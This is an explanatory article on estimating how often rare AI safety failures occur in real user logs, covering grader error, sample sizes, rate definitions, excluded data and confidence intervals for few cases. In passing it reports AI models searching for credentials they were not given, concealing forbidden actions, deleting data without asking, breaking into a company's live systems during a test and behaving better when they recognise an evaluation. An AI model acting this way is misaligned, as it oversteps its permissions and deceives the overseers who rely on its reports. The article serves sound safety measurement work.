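# Measuring rare AI behaviours in real user logs

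## What makes a rare behaviour hard to see in user logs

AI developers, and sometimes outside researchers, search stored user conversations for behaviour that bears on safety, such as false claims of having used a tool, replies that reinforce a user's delusions, and unsafe help for someone who talks about self-harm. They usually want to measure how often the behaviour occurs. Without a rate, a developer cannot tell whether a new model does better than the old one, or whether a safeguard had any effect. But many of these behaviours occur only a few times per 100,000 replies, or less often. A sample of ordinary size may contain no cases, or so few that labelling mistakes outnumber them.

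A hypothetical chat service has 10 million conversations in a week, and in 550 of them (5.5 in 100,000) the model shows a behaviour that worries its developer. Nobody at the company knows this number, and the safety team has to estimate the rate from the 20,000 conversations it can check. A random sample of that size contains 1.1 cases on average, and about one sample in three contains none.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), an OpenAI study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, found that GPT-5.1 gave unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide in 5.5 of every 100,000 replies.

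### The terms, in the example's numbers

A user log is the record of a real conversation between a user and an AI system. The invented service adds 10 million logs in its week. Each user message and each model reply in a log is one turn, so five questions with five answers make ten turns. The base rate, or prevalence, is the true share of turns, conversations or users that show the behaviour. Here, 550 of the 10 million conversations show it, which is a base rate of 0.0055%.

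A grader decides which conversations count. It can be a person, a classifier or, most often now, another language model with written instructions. Suppose the service's grader flags 495 of the 550 real cases. Its sensitivity (also called recall) is then 90%. Suppose it also leaves 99.9% of the harmless conversations unflagged. That share is its specificity, and the other 0.1% is its false positive rate. The service has almost 10 million harmless conversations, so even this low rate produces about 10,000 false flags. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real cases, is then only about 5%.

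In a uniform sample, every conversation has the same chance of being drawn. For the team with 20,000 checks, that chance is one in 500.

### Where the noise comes from

The signal-to-noise ratio is the rate divided by the random error of its estimate, which is the typical gap between the estimate and the truth if the team repeated the draw many times. A uniform sample of 20,000 contains 1.1 real cases on average, and the count typically differs from that average by about 1, even if the labels are perfect. The ratio is therefore about 1, meaning the random error is about as large as the rate the team wants to measure.

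By the same definition, a change in the rate is even harder to see. If the behaviour became twice as common the next week, a second sample of 20,000 would contain 2.2 cases on average. The average difference between the two weeks would be 1.1 cases, with a random error of about 1.8, so even a doubling of a serious safety failure would be hard to tell from chance.

Noise comes from chance in which conversations the team samples, mistakes in labelling, and changes in the users and the product. Collecting more data reliably reduces only the sampling error.

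By chance, about 33% of samples of 20,000 will contain no case, 37% will contain one, 20% two, and 10% three or more. Two teams sampling the same week could therefore report rates of zero and 15 in 100,000 without either making an error. A sample of 500,000 would contain about 27 cases and raise the signal-to-noise ratio to a little over 5. Checking all 10 million would remove this noise for that week.

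Small counts also make published comparisons uncertain. In Williams and colleagues' data, replies that supported extremism rose from 0.1 in 100,000 under GPT-5 to 2.0 under GPT-5.1, roughly an eighteenfold increase after a small adjustment that keeps ratios finite when a count is zero. The study drew on about 200,000 GPT-5.1 conversations, so 2.0 in 100,000 is about four replies. The increase may well be real, but one or two more or fewer cases for either model would have changed the ratio a great deal.

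A larger sample does not correct for labelling mistakes. With the grader described above, a sample of 20,000 conversations yields about 20 false flags and one real case. A sample ten times as large yields about 200 false flags and ten real cases, in the same proportion. Random variation in which conversations the grader gets wrong averages out as the sample grows, but the grader's error rate stays the same. If the team simply counts flags, its estimate converges on about 105 in 100,000, some 19 times the true rate.

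The signal-to-noise ratio can be high even when almost all the flags are false alarms. Here, a million conversations would produce about 1,050 flags with a random error of about 32, a ratio above 30, yet nearly all of those flags would be wrong. Fixing this takes a better grader or a careful measurement of how often the current one errs. Both require work on the labels, and collecting more logs can't replace that work. Williams and colleagues present their rates as the output of fixed graders that they had validated but that "may be imperfect", and every rate of this kind should be read the same way.

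When a behaviour is very rare, every case a monitor flags may be a false alarm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that rates the severity of coding agents' misbehaviour. The highest level, 4, is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and only false positives and synthetic tests of the monitor had ever triggered it.

The remaining noise comes from changes in the traffic itself. Suppose exam season brings more distressed students to the invented service, and the number of cases rises from 550 to 700 while the model stays the same. Even a perfect count of every conversation would show that rise. It is noise only if the question is whether the model has got worse, which is very often what people want to know.

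Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates and found that the typical category's rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from that model to the next. In the categories that moved most, the change of model mattered more. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of users, because OpenAI also updated system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) and made other adjustments while the models were in service. The causes are even harder to separate over longer periods. The Decoder reported that an Anthropic study of conversations with its model Claude found a rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or judgement. Anthropic could not say why. The user base may have changed, or people may have grown used to AI and begun to raise more vulnerable subjects.

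The measured rate of a rare behaviour can swing from week to week even when the model stays the same, and collecting more conversations from the same week does not solve this. Logs from more weeks help somewhat, because a team can see how far the rate swings without a model change and check whether a new model's rate falls outside that range. However, these logs alone do not explain why the rate swings.

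### Why evaluators use logs anyway

Developers often write test prompts on which the behaviour is common. This avoids most of these difficulties and gives a far better signal-to-noise ratio, but it measures the failure rate on the test, not in real use. On a set of deliberately difficult self-harm prompts, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies 7.2% of the time, according to Williams and colleagues, which is more than a thousand times its rate in ordinary traffic. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the hard prompts rose from 5.1% to 7.2%, while the rate in traffic barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.5 in 100,000. Hard prompts are useful for stress-testing a model, but measuring how often a failure reaches users requires the mix of requests that users really make.

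The ChatGPT logs in that study came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out business accounts, temporary chats, traffic from outside developers' software and any conversation with an attached file. A rate measured from such logs describes the traffic left after these exclusions rather than all ChatGPT use.

Logs can also contain failures that nobody thought to write a test for, and this may be the stronger reason to use them. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, gave AI graders no list of failures, but had them look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and then judge whether the model had caused it. The model was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its behaviour in conversations where the user's mood worsened as in others. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet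 macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. The model wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or providing a backup. The failure became visible only when the user ran the code and complained, so a test that ends with the model's reply would have missed it.

Before Anthropic allowed Claude Mythos Preview into its internal coding tools, a team spent 24 hours testing the model for signs of misalignment. Anthropic's assessment of the model reports that this testing missed the most worrying behaviours, which were found only by monitoring internal use. Early versions had searched for credentials they had not been given and, very occasionally, concealed actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden. Anthropic says the testing missed these behaviours partly because many of the worst ones are so rare that it takes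 a large number of transcripts to find one, and partly because its automated tester was poor at simulating the very long working sessions in which they occurred.

A model that recognises an evaluation may behave better than it otherwise would. When asked to sort transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled nearly all of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only a small share of real conversations. Test recognition is much less of a concern with logs of a deployed model, because even if the model suspected a test, its reply went to a real user, and the evaluator wants to count the replies real users received.

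Logs are still not sufficient on their own, and catastrophic failures should be looked for before they appear there. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method of giving logged conversations to a new model, and puts the limit of its experiments at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. For anything rarer, the company still relies on adversarial testing and targeted risk analysis.

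### How much a low rate matters

A behaviour that occurs once in a million replies has about a one in a thousand chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 prompts, but at a billion replies a day it occurs about 1,000 times a day. This mismatch is central to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which argues that because evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries and deployed models process billions daily, a model can pass every test and still fail after release, even if the kinds of question it receives do not change.

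Anthropic's *Who’s in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations for severe "disempowerment potential", where the AI's influence threatens to displace the user's own judgement. It put the rate at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the domain. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reported a rate of one in 1,300 for one form, severe distortion of the user's picture of reality. The Decoder gave the daily equivalent as about 76,000 conversations, which implies total traffic of roughly 100 million conversations a day. The arithmetic is sound, but it multiplies the grader's mistakes along with the real cases, and the study counted potential for harm rather than confirmed harm.

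Some behaviours matter even if they happen only once. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident during a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI models broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The table shows published rates and what the invented service would face at each one. The first three rates are per reply and the fourth is per coding transcript, so they can be compared only by order of magnitude.

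| Rate | Published example | Source | Cases in 10 million conversations | Average number in a sample of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Disallowed sexual content, GPT-5.4: 110.2 in 100,000 | Williams and colleagues | 10,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Disallowed graphic violence, GPT-5.4: 13.7 in 100,000 | Williams and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Support for extremism, GPT-5.2: 0.8 in 100,000 | Williams and colleagues | 100 | 0.2 |
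| 1 in a million | Clear cover-ups by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview: below 1 in a million | Anthropic | 10 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 million | No measured rate | – | 1 | 0.002 |

Measurement works tolerably well near the top of this scale. OpenAI gave two models the same 54,218 logged coding tasks and counted serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags, about one in 740 tasks, and its successor GPT-6 Astra received 34, about one in 1,600. If we treat the two counts as independent, the difference of 39 has a standard error of about 10, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain it. At the invented service's rate of one in 18,000, the same number of tasks would have contained about three cases.

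At lower rates, the reported figures become upper limits. Anthropic reported clearly dishonest behaviour by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in 500,000 completions, and warned that cover-ups might be more common in other kinds of use that give more opportunity for them. At one in 10 million, the closest thing to evidence is a failure to detect the behaviour. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions by its internal coding agents over five months, and no real session triggered the highest severity level, according to IT Brief Australia. The true rate could be zero, or the monitor could be poor at recognising the behaviour.

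## Defining the behaviour and what it is counted against

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The two figures can differ by a factor of seven and both be right because the first is a share of users and the second is a share of messages. OpenAI gave similar pairs of figures for suicidal intent and for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

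| What the user shows | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thinking or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

One message is enough to put a user in the middle column, and most people send many messages unrelated to their mental health. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reported 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 26 each. On those totals, 0.07% of users is 490,000 people and 0.01% of messages is 1.8 million, so the average affected user sent about four such messages in the week. Because OpenAI rounded its percentages, the true average could be from about two to six.

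The same calculation for suicide gives about nine messages per user, but that number means little because the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure does not. The three rows also cannot be added up, since some users appear in more than one.

### Turns, conversations and users

Suppose the invented service's 10 million conversations contain 50 million replies and come from 4 million users. Its 550 affected conversations contain 1,100 bad replies and come from 400 of those users. The rate is then 2.2 in 100,000 replies, 5.5 in 100,000 conversations or 10 in 100,000 users. Converting one of these rates into another requires knowing how the failures cluster. A team that knew only the reply rate, and assumed that failures fall at random across conversations of five replies, would expect about 1,100 affected conversations, twice the true number.

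Counting replies works well for comparing models, because each reply is one response to one situation. Williams and colleagues count replies by drawing user messages at random and grading only the reply that follows each one. But long conversations carry more weight in this count. One conversation that goes wrong for hundreds of turns can add hundreds of bad replies to the total while affecting one person.

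Some behaviour builds up over several turns, so it is more natural to count it per conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, mainly scores the reply to a user's first message. It also includes 229 real conversations, two to five turns long, in which the first violation came after the first exchange. A grader that read only first replies would miss all of these violations. But longer conversations give the model more chances to fail. If a new model keeps people talking for longer, the share of conversations with a violation can rise even though each reply is as safe as before.

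A count of users comes closest to the number of people at risk, but it depends on the length of the period. OpenAI's weekly figure for users showing signs of psychosis or mania is 0.07%. Over four weeks, that could remain 0.07% if they were the same people each week, or reach 0.28% if they were different people.

### What the user brings and what the model does

All six of OpenAI's figures describe users. None of them shows how often ChatGPT responded badly. For that, an evaluator needs two quantities and their product:

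rate of failures = how often the risky situation arises × how often the model fails when it does

OpenAI's prevalence figures belong to the first term, but the same post reported progress on the second. Compared with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, the updated model gave 65% fewer replies that fell short of the desired behaviour in difficult mental-health conversations, 65% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% fewer in those involving emotional reliance. OpenAI published these relative reductions without the underlying failure rates, so outsiders can't calculate the product of the two terms.

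The overall rate can stay almost the same even when the second term, the failure rate among relevant conversations, falls by 65%. Suppose that 5,500 of the invented service's 10 million weekly conversations involve a user in distress, and the model fails in 10% of them, giving the same 550 cases as before. The developer then releases a model that fails in only 3.5% of such conversations. More people also start using the service to talk about personal trouble, and these conversations rise to 15,000 a week, with the total unchanged. The new model fails in 525 of them, so the overall rate falls only from 5.5 to 5.25 in 100,000. A team that tracked only this rate would conclude that the new model had barely helped. But a user in distress now faces about a third of the earlier risk, and the old model would have failed 1,500 times in the same week.

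The right number to use depends on the decision. The second term is the fairest basis for judging the model, while the product of the terms shows how many failures reach users. The first term helps a company decide how much human support to provide.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in public data on American chatbot users. It estimated that conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. It also estimated that the number in which the AI encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while their share of the total fell from 60% to about a third.

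The totals deserve little trust. The study applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to every platform and every month, so all of the estimated growth in exposure comes from growth in the number of users. It also took its failure shares from OpenAI's tests on deliberately hard conversations, which probably inflates the harm estimates for both years. The finding that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell is more believable, but still uncertain. The study's own simulation gave that outcome a 59% probability and gave a 32% probability to a result too unclear to classify.

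Dividing one published rate by another does not reliably give the second term, the share of risky situations in which the model fails. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found replies that encouraged emotional reliance at a rate of 32.1 in 100,000. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages, or 30 in 100,000, show heightened attachment. Dividing the first rate by the second would mean that the model failed in 107% of risky situations, which is impossible.

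The answer is impossible because the two figures come from different months and different sets of models, and because their definitions do not match. A model can encourage dependence in a user who has shown no sign of it, so some failures occur outside the situation counted in the denominator. For psychosis and mania, the same division gives 52%, which looks plausible but is no more reliable. The message estimate covers signs of psychosis or mania, whereas the mental-health category that OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced also covers isolated delusions. To measure the second term properly, a team has to define the situation, find the conversations that meet the definition, and grade the replies in those same conversations.

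### Where the definition draws the line

OpenAI warned that with events this uncommon, "even small differences in how we measure them" can change the reported numbers significantly. If a behaviour occurs in one message in 10,000, a slightly looser definition that counts one more message per 10,000 doubles the measured rate. The same loosening would barely change the rate for a behaviour that occurred in 5% of messages.

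Severity thresholds have the largest effect on the measured rate. Mengesha and colleagues count a failure to discourage self-harm, Williams and colleagues count "unsafe assistance", and OpenAI's 65% reduction is in replies that did not fully meet the company's standard. A kind reply that did not mention a crisis line might count under the first and third definitions but not the second. A headline could describe any of the three as the rate at which a chatbot mishandles suicidal users.

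Even when researchers agree on a definition, the count can depend on the tool used to detect the behaviour. *ShareChat* (2025), which presents a dataset of real chatbot conversations, applied two toxicity detectors to the same data and found a toxic reply in 3.0% to 5.8% of conversations, depending on the detector. Toxicity is far more common than the failures discussed here.

Changing a definition between two measurements can create an apparent trend or hide a real one. OpenAI says it will keep refining its definitions and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. The remedy is to apply the new definition to the old logs as well. Williams and colleagues did something similar when OpenAI's graders changed, recalculating GPT-5's scores on the company's hard test prompts before comparing them with those of later models.

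Experts also disagree about where the line belongs. The clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. How good that is depends on what share of the replies were undesirable. If half were, two clinicians guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. If only a fifth were, and each clinician guessed "undesirable" a fifth of the time, they would agree 68% of the time, which is not much lower than the rate the reviewers achieved.

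Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much weaker agreement. Three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental-health prompts. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything under 0.40 usually counts as unacceptable, and was worst on suicide and self-harm. The disagreements were also systematic. On some items, one psychiatrist's average score differed from another's by as much as 1.69 points out of 5. In interviews, one psychiatrist described putting safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural background. Adding more raters with each of these priorities would not cancel out the differences.

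Three psychiatrists are a small group, though, and other clinicians have agreed far more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. They read whole conversations rather than single replies and used a different rubric, so the two studies do not contradict each other. The second study shows that clinicians can apply a definition consistently, but not that the definition counts the right cases.

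For the invented service, one clinician might count 300 bad conversations and another 900. A majority vote would produce a figure in between, which might match neither clinician's view of what a bad reply is. Reporting both the strict and the broad count is more informative because it shows how much of the rate depends on judgement.

### What the logs leave out

Every rate also depends on which conversations were available to count. Besides the exclusions in OpenAI's safety study, Chatterji and colleagues left out users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and banned or deactivated accounts. For a rate meant to describe all use of a chatbot, the table gives the likely effect of each omission, inferred from who is missing rather than measured.

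| Missing from the logs | Likely error in the measured rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users who opted out | Unknown | They may be more private, more technical or more vulnerable than others |
| Temporary and deleted chats | Too low for sensitive subjects | People may use or delete them to avoid leaving a record |
| Business chats | Too high for emotional harms, perhaps too low for false claims about completed work | Business users bring more tasks and fewer personal troubles |
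| Chats with attachments | Too low for false claims about files, otherwise unknown | The failure needs a file |
| Under-18s | Probably too low for self-harm | Many of the best-known cases involve teenagers, though news coverage may exaggerate their share |
| Banned accounts | Too low for disallowed content | Some users lose their accounts for seeking it |
| Logged-out users | Unknown | Little is known about who they are |

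The lack of business use is the easiest gap to confirm. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a regularly updated set of usage statistics, covers only personal accounts, and the company says the data probably underrepresents business and technical use.

Leaving out even a small group of conversations can greatly distort the measured rate of a rare behaviour. If 10% of conversations are missing and the model fails three times as often in them as in the rest, the true overall rate is 20% higher than the measured one. If it fails twenty times as often in them, the true rate is almost three times the measured one. A ratio of twenty would be strange for a common behaviour, but it is quite possible for one that occurs among a fraction of a percent of users, especially if those users prefer temporary chats.

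Medical researchers have studied the effect of consent more closely and found that it makes some conditions look more common than they are and others less common. In *REPRESENT*, a study of more than 40,000 hospital patients, 64% did not agree to let researchers use their data. Those who agreed were more likely to have cancer or chronic heart disease and less likely to have dementia or a drug problem. *Active (Opt-In) Consent Underestimates Mean BMI-z* compared two ways of recruiting schoolchildren and found that requiring active consent understated obesity among girls by 6.4 percentage points.

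OpenAI may use conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user objects, so fewer users are probably missing from the data than if they had to opt in. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a review of research on health records, found an average consent rate of 84% where patients had to agree and 97% in the one study where they had to object. But a small group of missing users can still account for many of the rare cases, and these medical results don't indicate whether leaving them out would make the measured rate too high or too low.

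Logs also miss harm that follows a conversation, because they end when the user stops typing. This does not bias a count of bad replies, but that count could be too high or too low if someone treats it as a count of injuries, since a dangerous reply may hurt nobody and a reply that passed the grader may contribute to harm days later. Evidence of such harm comes from other sources. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reported that 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, and noted that such links do not establish the cause.

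The measured rate is almost certainly too low because graders that read one conversation at a time miss patterns spread over several. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes users who give subtle signs of harmful intent in one conversation and make a related request in another, which can look harmless on its own. Catching these cases means following a user across conversations, which conflicts with protecting that user's privacy. Williams and colleagues removed account identifiers from their logs before the analysis. Without those or some other link, a grader can't reliably tell which conversations belong to the same person.

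## How many conversations a uniform sample needs

The number of conversations a team must sample depends on the behaviour's base rate and the precision the team wants. The sample sizes below are minimums, because the calculations assume a grader that never makes mistakes and real graders make some.

### The chance of finding any case

If a share p of conversations show the behaviour, a randomly drawn conversation is free of it with probability 1 − p, and a whole sample of n is free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. It follows that:

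chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np), where np is the average number of cases in a sample of n conversations. For the invented service's sample of 20,000, np is 1.1, so the chance of finding nothing is e^(−1.1), or 33%. To cut that chance to 5%, np has to be about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05, and that takes about 54,500 conversations.

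The same arithmetic gives an upper bound on an unknown rate, known as the rule of three. Suppose the team doesn't know p and finds no cases in n conversations. If the true rate were above 3/n, a sample of that size would contain at least one case more than 95% of the time, so the team can treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate. The rule is well known in medicine, where Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when a series of operations has had no complications. If a sample of 20,000 conversations contains no cases, the bound is 15 in 100,000, almost three times the service's true rate. The week could contain 1,500 cases, and a sample of this size would still miss all of them one time in 20.

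The 3 in the rule depends on the confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records match a description, uses 2.3/n for a 90% bound. However, it never sets the upper limit below 1%, which is far too coarse for rare behaviour. Some statistical software gives about 3.7/n and calls it a 95% limit. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that an ordinary 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side. With zero cases there is no lower side, so the upper limit has 97.5% confidence. Three teams that found no cases in the same sample of 20,000 conversations could therefore report upper limits of 11.5, 15 and 18.4 in 100,000.

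*Bellman Language Models* (2026), a study of AI agents, applies the rule to situations an agent has never met, with two conditions. The team must fix n in advance, and it must restart the count if the mix of tasks changes. Breaking the first condition can cause large errors when cases are rare. If a team reads logs until it finds its first case, then estimates the rate as one divided by the number it has read, the median estimate is 44% too high. At the invented service's rate, the average estimate would be almost ten times the true rate, because the first case occasionally turns up very early.

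An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose the team tracks 20 behaviours and finds none of them in 20,000 conversations. The bound for each behaviour is 15 in 100,000, so the 20 bounds add up to 300 in 100,000. But because none of the sampled conversations contains any of the behaviours, the bound for all 20 together is also 15 in 100,000.

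Some published detection limits are lower than the rule of three would give. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 public conversations and said their method could estimate rates as low as 0.001%, or one case in the sample. They noted that a 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires a true rate of about 0.003%. At 0.001%, the chance is 63%. OpenAI gave a limit of one in 200,000 messages for its own experiments. If the sample contains 200,000 messages, there is also a 37% chance of seeing no case at that rate.

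### How much a clean sample proves

A clean sample, meaning one with no failures, is stronger evidence against a high failure rate than against a low one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this by how far a clean result should shift the odds between two possible rates. A clean result on 520 test prompts is 77% as likely if the failure rate is one in 1,000 as it is if the rate is half that, so it barely helps to decide between the two. But for failures that occur 1% of the time, 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the risk of wrongly passing the model below 5%.

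Suppose the invented service adds a safeguard that its developer hopes has halved the rate, from 5.5 to 2.75 in 100,000. A sample of 20,000 conversations would contain no cases 33% of the time at the old rate and 58% of the time at the new one, so finding none should multiply the odds that the safeguard halved the rate by only 1.7. Multiplying them by ten would take about 84,000 conversations with no cases. But even if the safeguard had halved the rate, a sample that large would contain no cases only one time in ten. To confirm an improvement of this kind, the team would do better to draw enough conversations to count cases than to wait for a sample with none.

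Kaur assumes that cost limits a benchmark to 100,000 trials in practice. If the original rate of a behaviour is below about 1.4 in 100,000, finding no instances in that many trials less than doubles the odds that the rate has halved. Developers who grade their own logs automatically can go beyond 100,000, and with 700,000 conversations the threshold falls to about 0.2 in 100,000.

### From finding a case to measuring a rate

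The number of cases in a uniform sample averages np and has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), which for a rare behaviour is almost exactly √(np). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative error of the estimated rate:

relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ √(np)

The relative precision of the estimate depends on the number of cases the team finds. Finding 20 cases gives a random error of about 22% of the estimate, whether the sample contains 20,000 conversations or 2 million.

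About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. To get within 20% of the truth that often, the team needs 1.96/√(np) to equal 0.2, so np has to be 96. At 5.5 in 100,000, that means 1.75 million conversations, 32 times as many as the team needs for a 95% chance of seeing one case. Halving the error to 10% would take four times as many, or about 7 million. These figures are too high if the team only wants the rate for that one week, because drawing 1.75 million of the week's 10 million conversations without repeats covers enough of the traffic to reduce the error by about 9%.

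| True rate | Chance that 20,000 conversations contain no case | Sample for a 95% chance of at least one case | Sample for an estimate within 50% | Sample for an estimate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost zero | 3,000 | 15,400 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 30,000 | 154,000 | 960,000 |
| 5.5 in 100,000 (the invented service) | 33% | 54,500 | 280,000 | 1.75 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82% | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 9.6 million |
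| 1 in a million | 98% | 3 million | 15 million | 96 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.8% | 30 million | 154 million | 960 million |

The invented service would need almost ten weeks of its entire traffic to measure a rate of one in a million to within 20%, and almost two years for one in 10 million. By then the model would probably have changed several times. The 50% column is a rough guide, because it is based on only about 15 cases, and the uncertainty is not symmetrical at counts that small.

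### Intervals for a handful of cases

The textbook 95% interval, called the Wald interval, is the estimated rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It fails for rare behaviours because its standard error depends on the estimated rate. If the sample contains no cases, the estimated rate and standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero. With one case, the interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

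At the invented service, the third of samples that contain no cases would all give an interval from zero to zero, so the supposed 95% interval would contain the true rate only 67% of the time.

Collecting more data can make the interval less reliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 observations, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one case, whose intervals extend up to a rate equivalent to about 2.96 cases. At 592 observations, the expected number of cases reaches 2.96, so the intervals from these samples, about 15% of the total, no longer contain the true rate.

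Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise AI evaluators against using this formula with fewer than a few hundred data points. Their main simulation drew the true success rate uniformly from 0 to 100%. For rare behaviours, a few hundred is much too low a threshold, because even 20,000 conversations may contain only one case. The number of cases is a better check than the number of conversations.

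Another common method, the bootstrap, draws repeated samples from the team's own data and measures how much the estimate varies between them. If the data contain no cases, the new samples won't either, so this interval also contains only zero. In simulated pass-or-fail evaluations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value 82.5% of the time on average, and 17% of the time in the worst case.

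Three other intervals do much better:

- The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It leaves out a rate only if a count as high as the one observed, or as low, would have less than a 2.5% chance at that rate.
- The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation, but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the estimate.
- The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior worth half a case and half a non-case, adds the data, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. With zero cases, it sets the lower limit to zero.

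The table shows the results of all four formulas for a sample of 20,000, with rates per 100,000. The last row gives the share of samples in which each interval would contain the invented service's true rate of 5.5.

| Cases found | Estimated rate | Plus-or-minus formula | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 18.4 | 0 to 19.2 | 0 to 12.6 |
| 1 | 5 | −4.8 to 14.8 | 0.1 to 27.9 | 0.9 to 28.3 | 0.5 to 23.4 |
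| 5 | 25 | 3.1 to 46.9 | 8.1 to 58.3 | 10.7 to 58.5 | 9.5 to 54.8 |
| Contains the true rate | – | 67% | 99% | 97% | 97% |

Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative", because it contains the true rate more often than its stated confidence level requires and is wider as a result. They prefer the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples. However, both are less reliable when the true rate is very close to zero, as it is for rare behaviours. At a true rate that produces an average of 0.18 cases per sample, the Wilson interval contains that rate only 84% of the time, because its lower limit for a single case is slightly too high. The Jeffreys upper limit for zero cases is too low, and Brown and colleagues suggest replacing it with the Clopper–Pearson limit.

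Clopper–Pearson seems the best choice for a safety team that has found no cases or only one. Its upper limits in the table are no higher than Wilson's, and it never falls short of its stated confidence. With five or more cases, the choice among the three methods matters much less than avoiding the plus-or-minus formula.

These intervals can be very wide for published rates. Williams and colleagues' GPT-5.1 rate of 2.0 extremist replies in 100,000 comes from roughly four such replies, and its Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.5 to 5.1 in 100,000, a tenfold range.

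### Repeated cases from one user

Suppose a team finds 100 cases, then learns that they came from just ten users, with ten cases each. If the team wants the rate for the week it sampled, this does not affect the estimate's accuracy. Every conversation had the same chance of selection, so the estimate is unbiased, and its random error is the same as if the cases came from 100 different people. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a supporting result by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues. They found that whether an analyst needs to adjust for clusters depends on how the sample was drawn, and that similarity within a cluster is not enough to require adjustment.

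The team usually also wants to know about future users, and for that purpose the 100 cases carry about as much information as ten independent ones. Next month there might be five such users or 20. The standard correction is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

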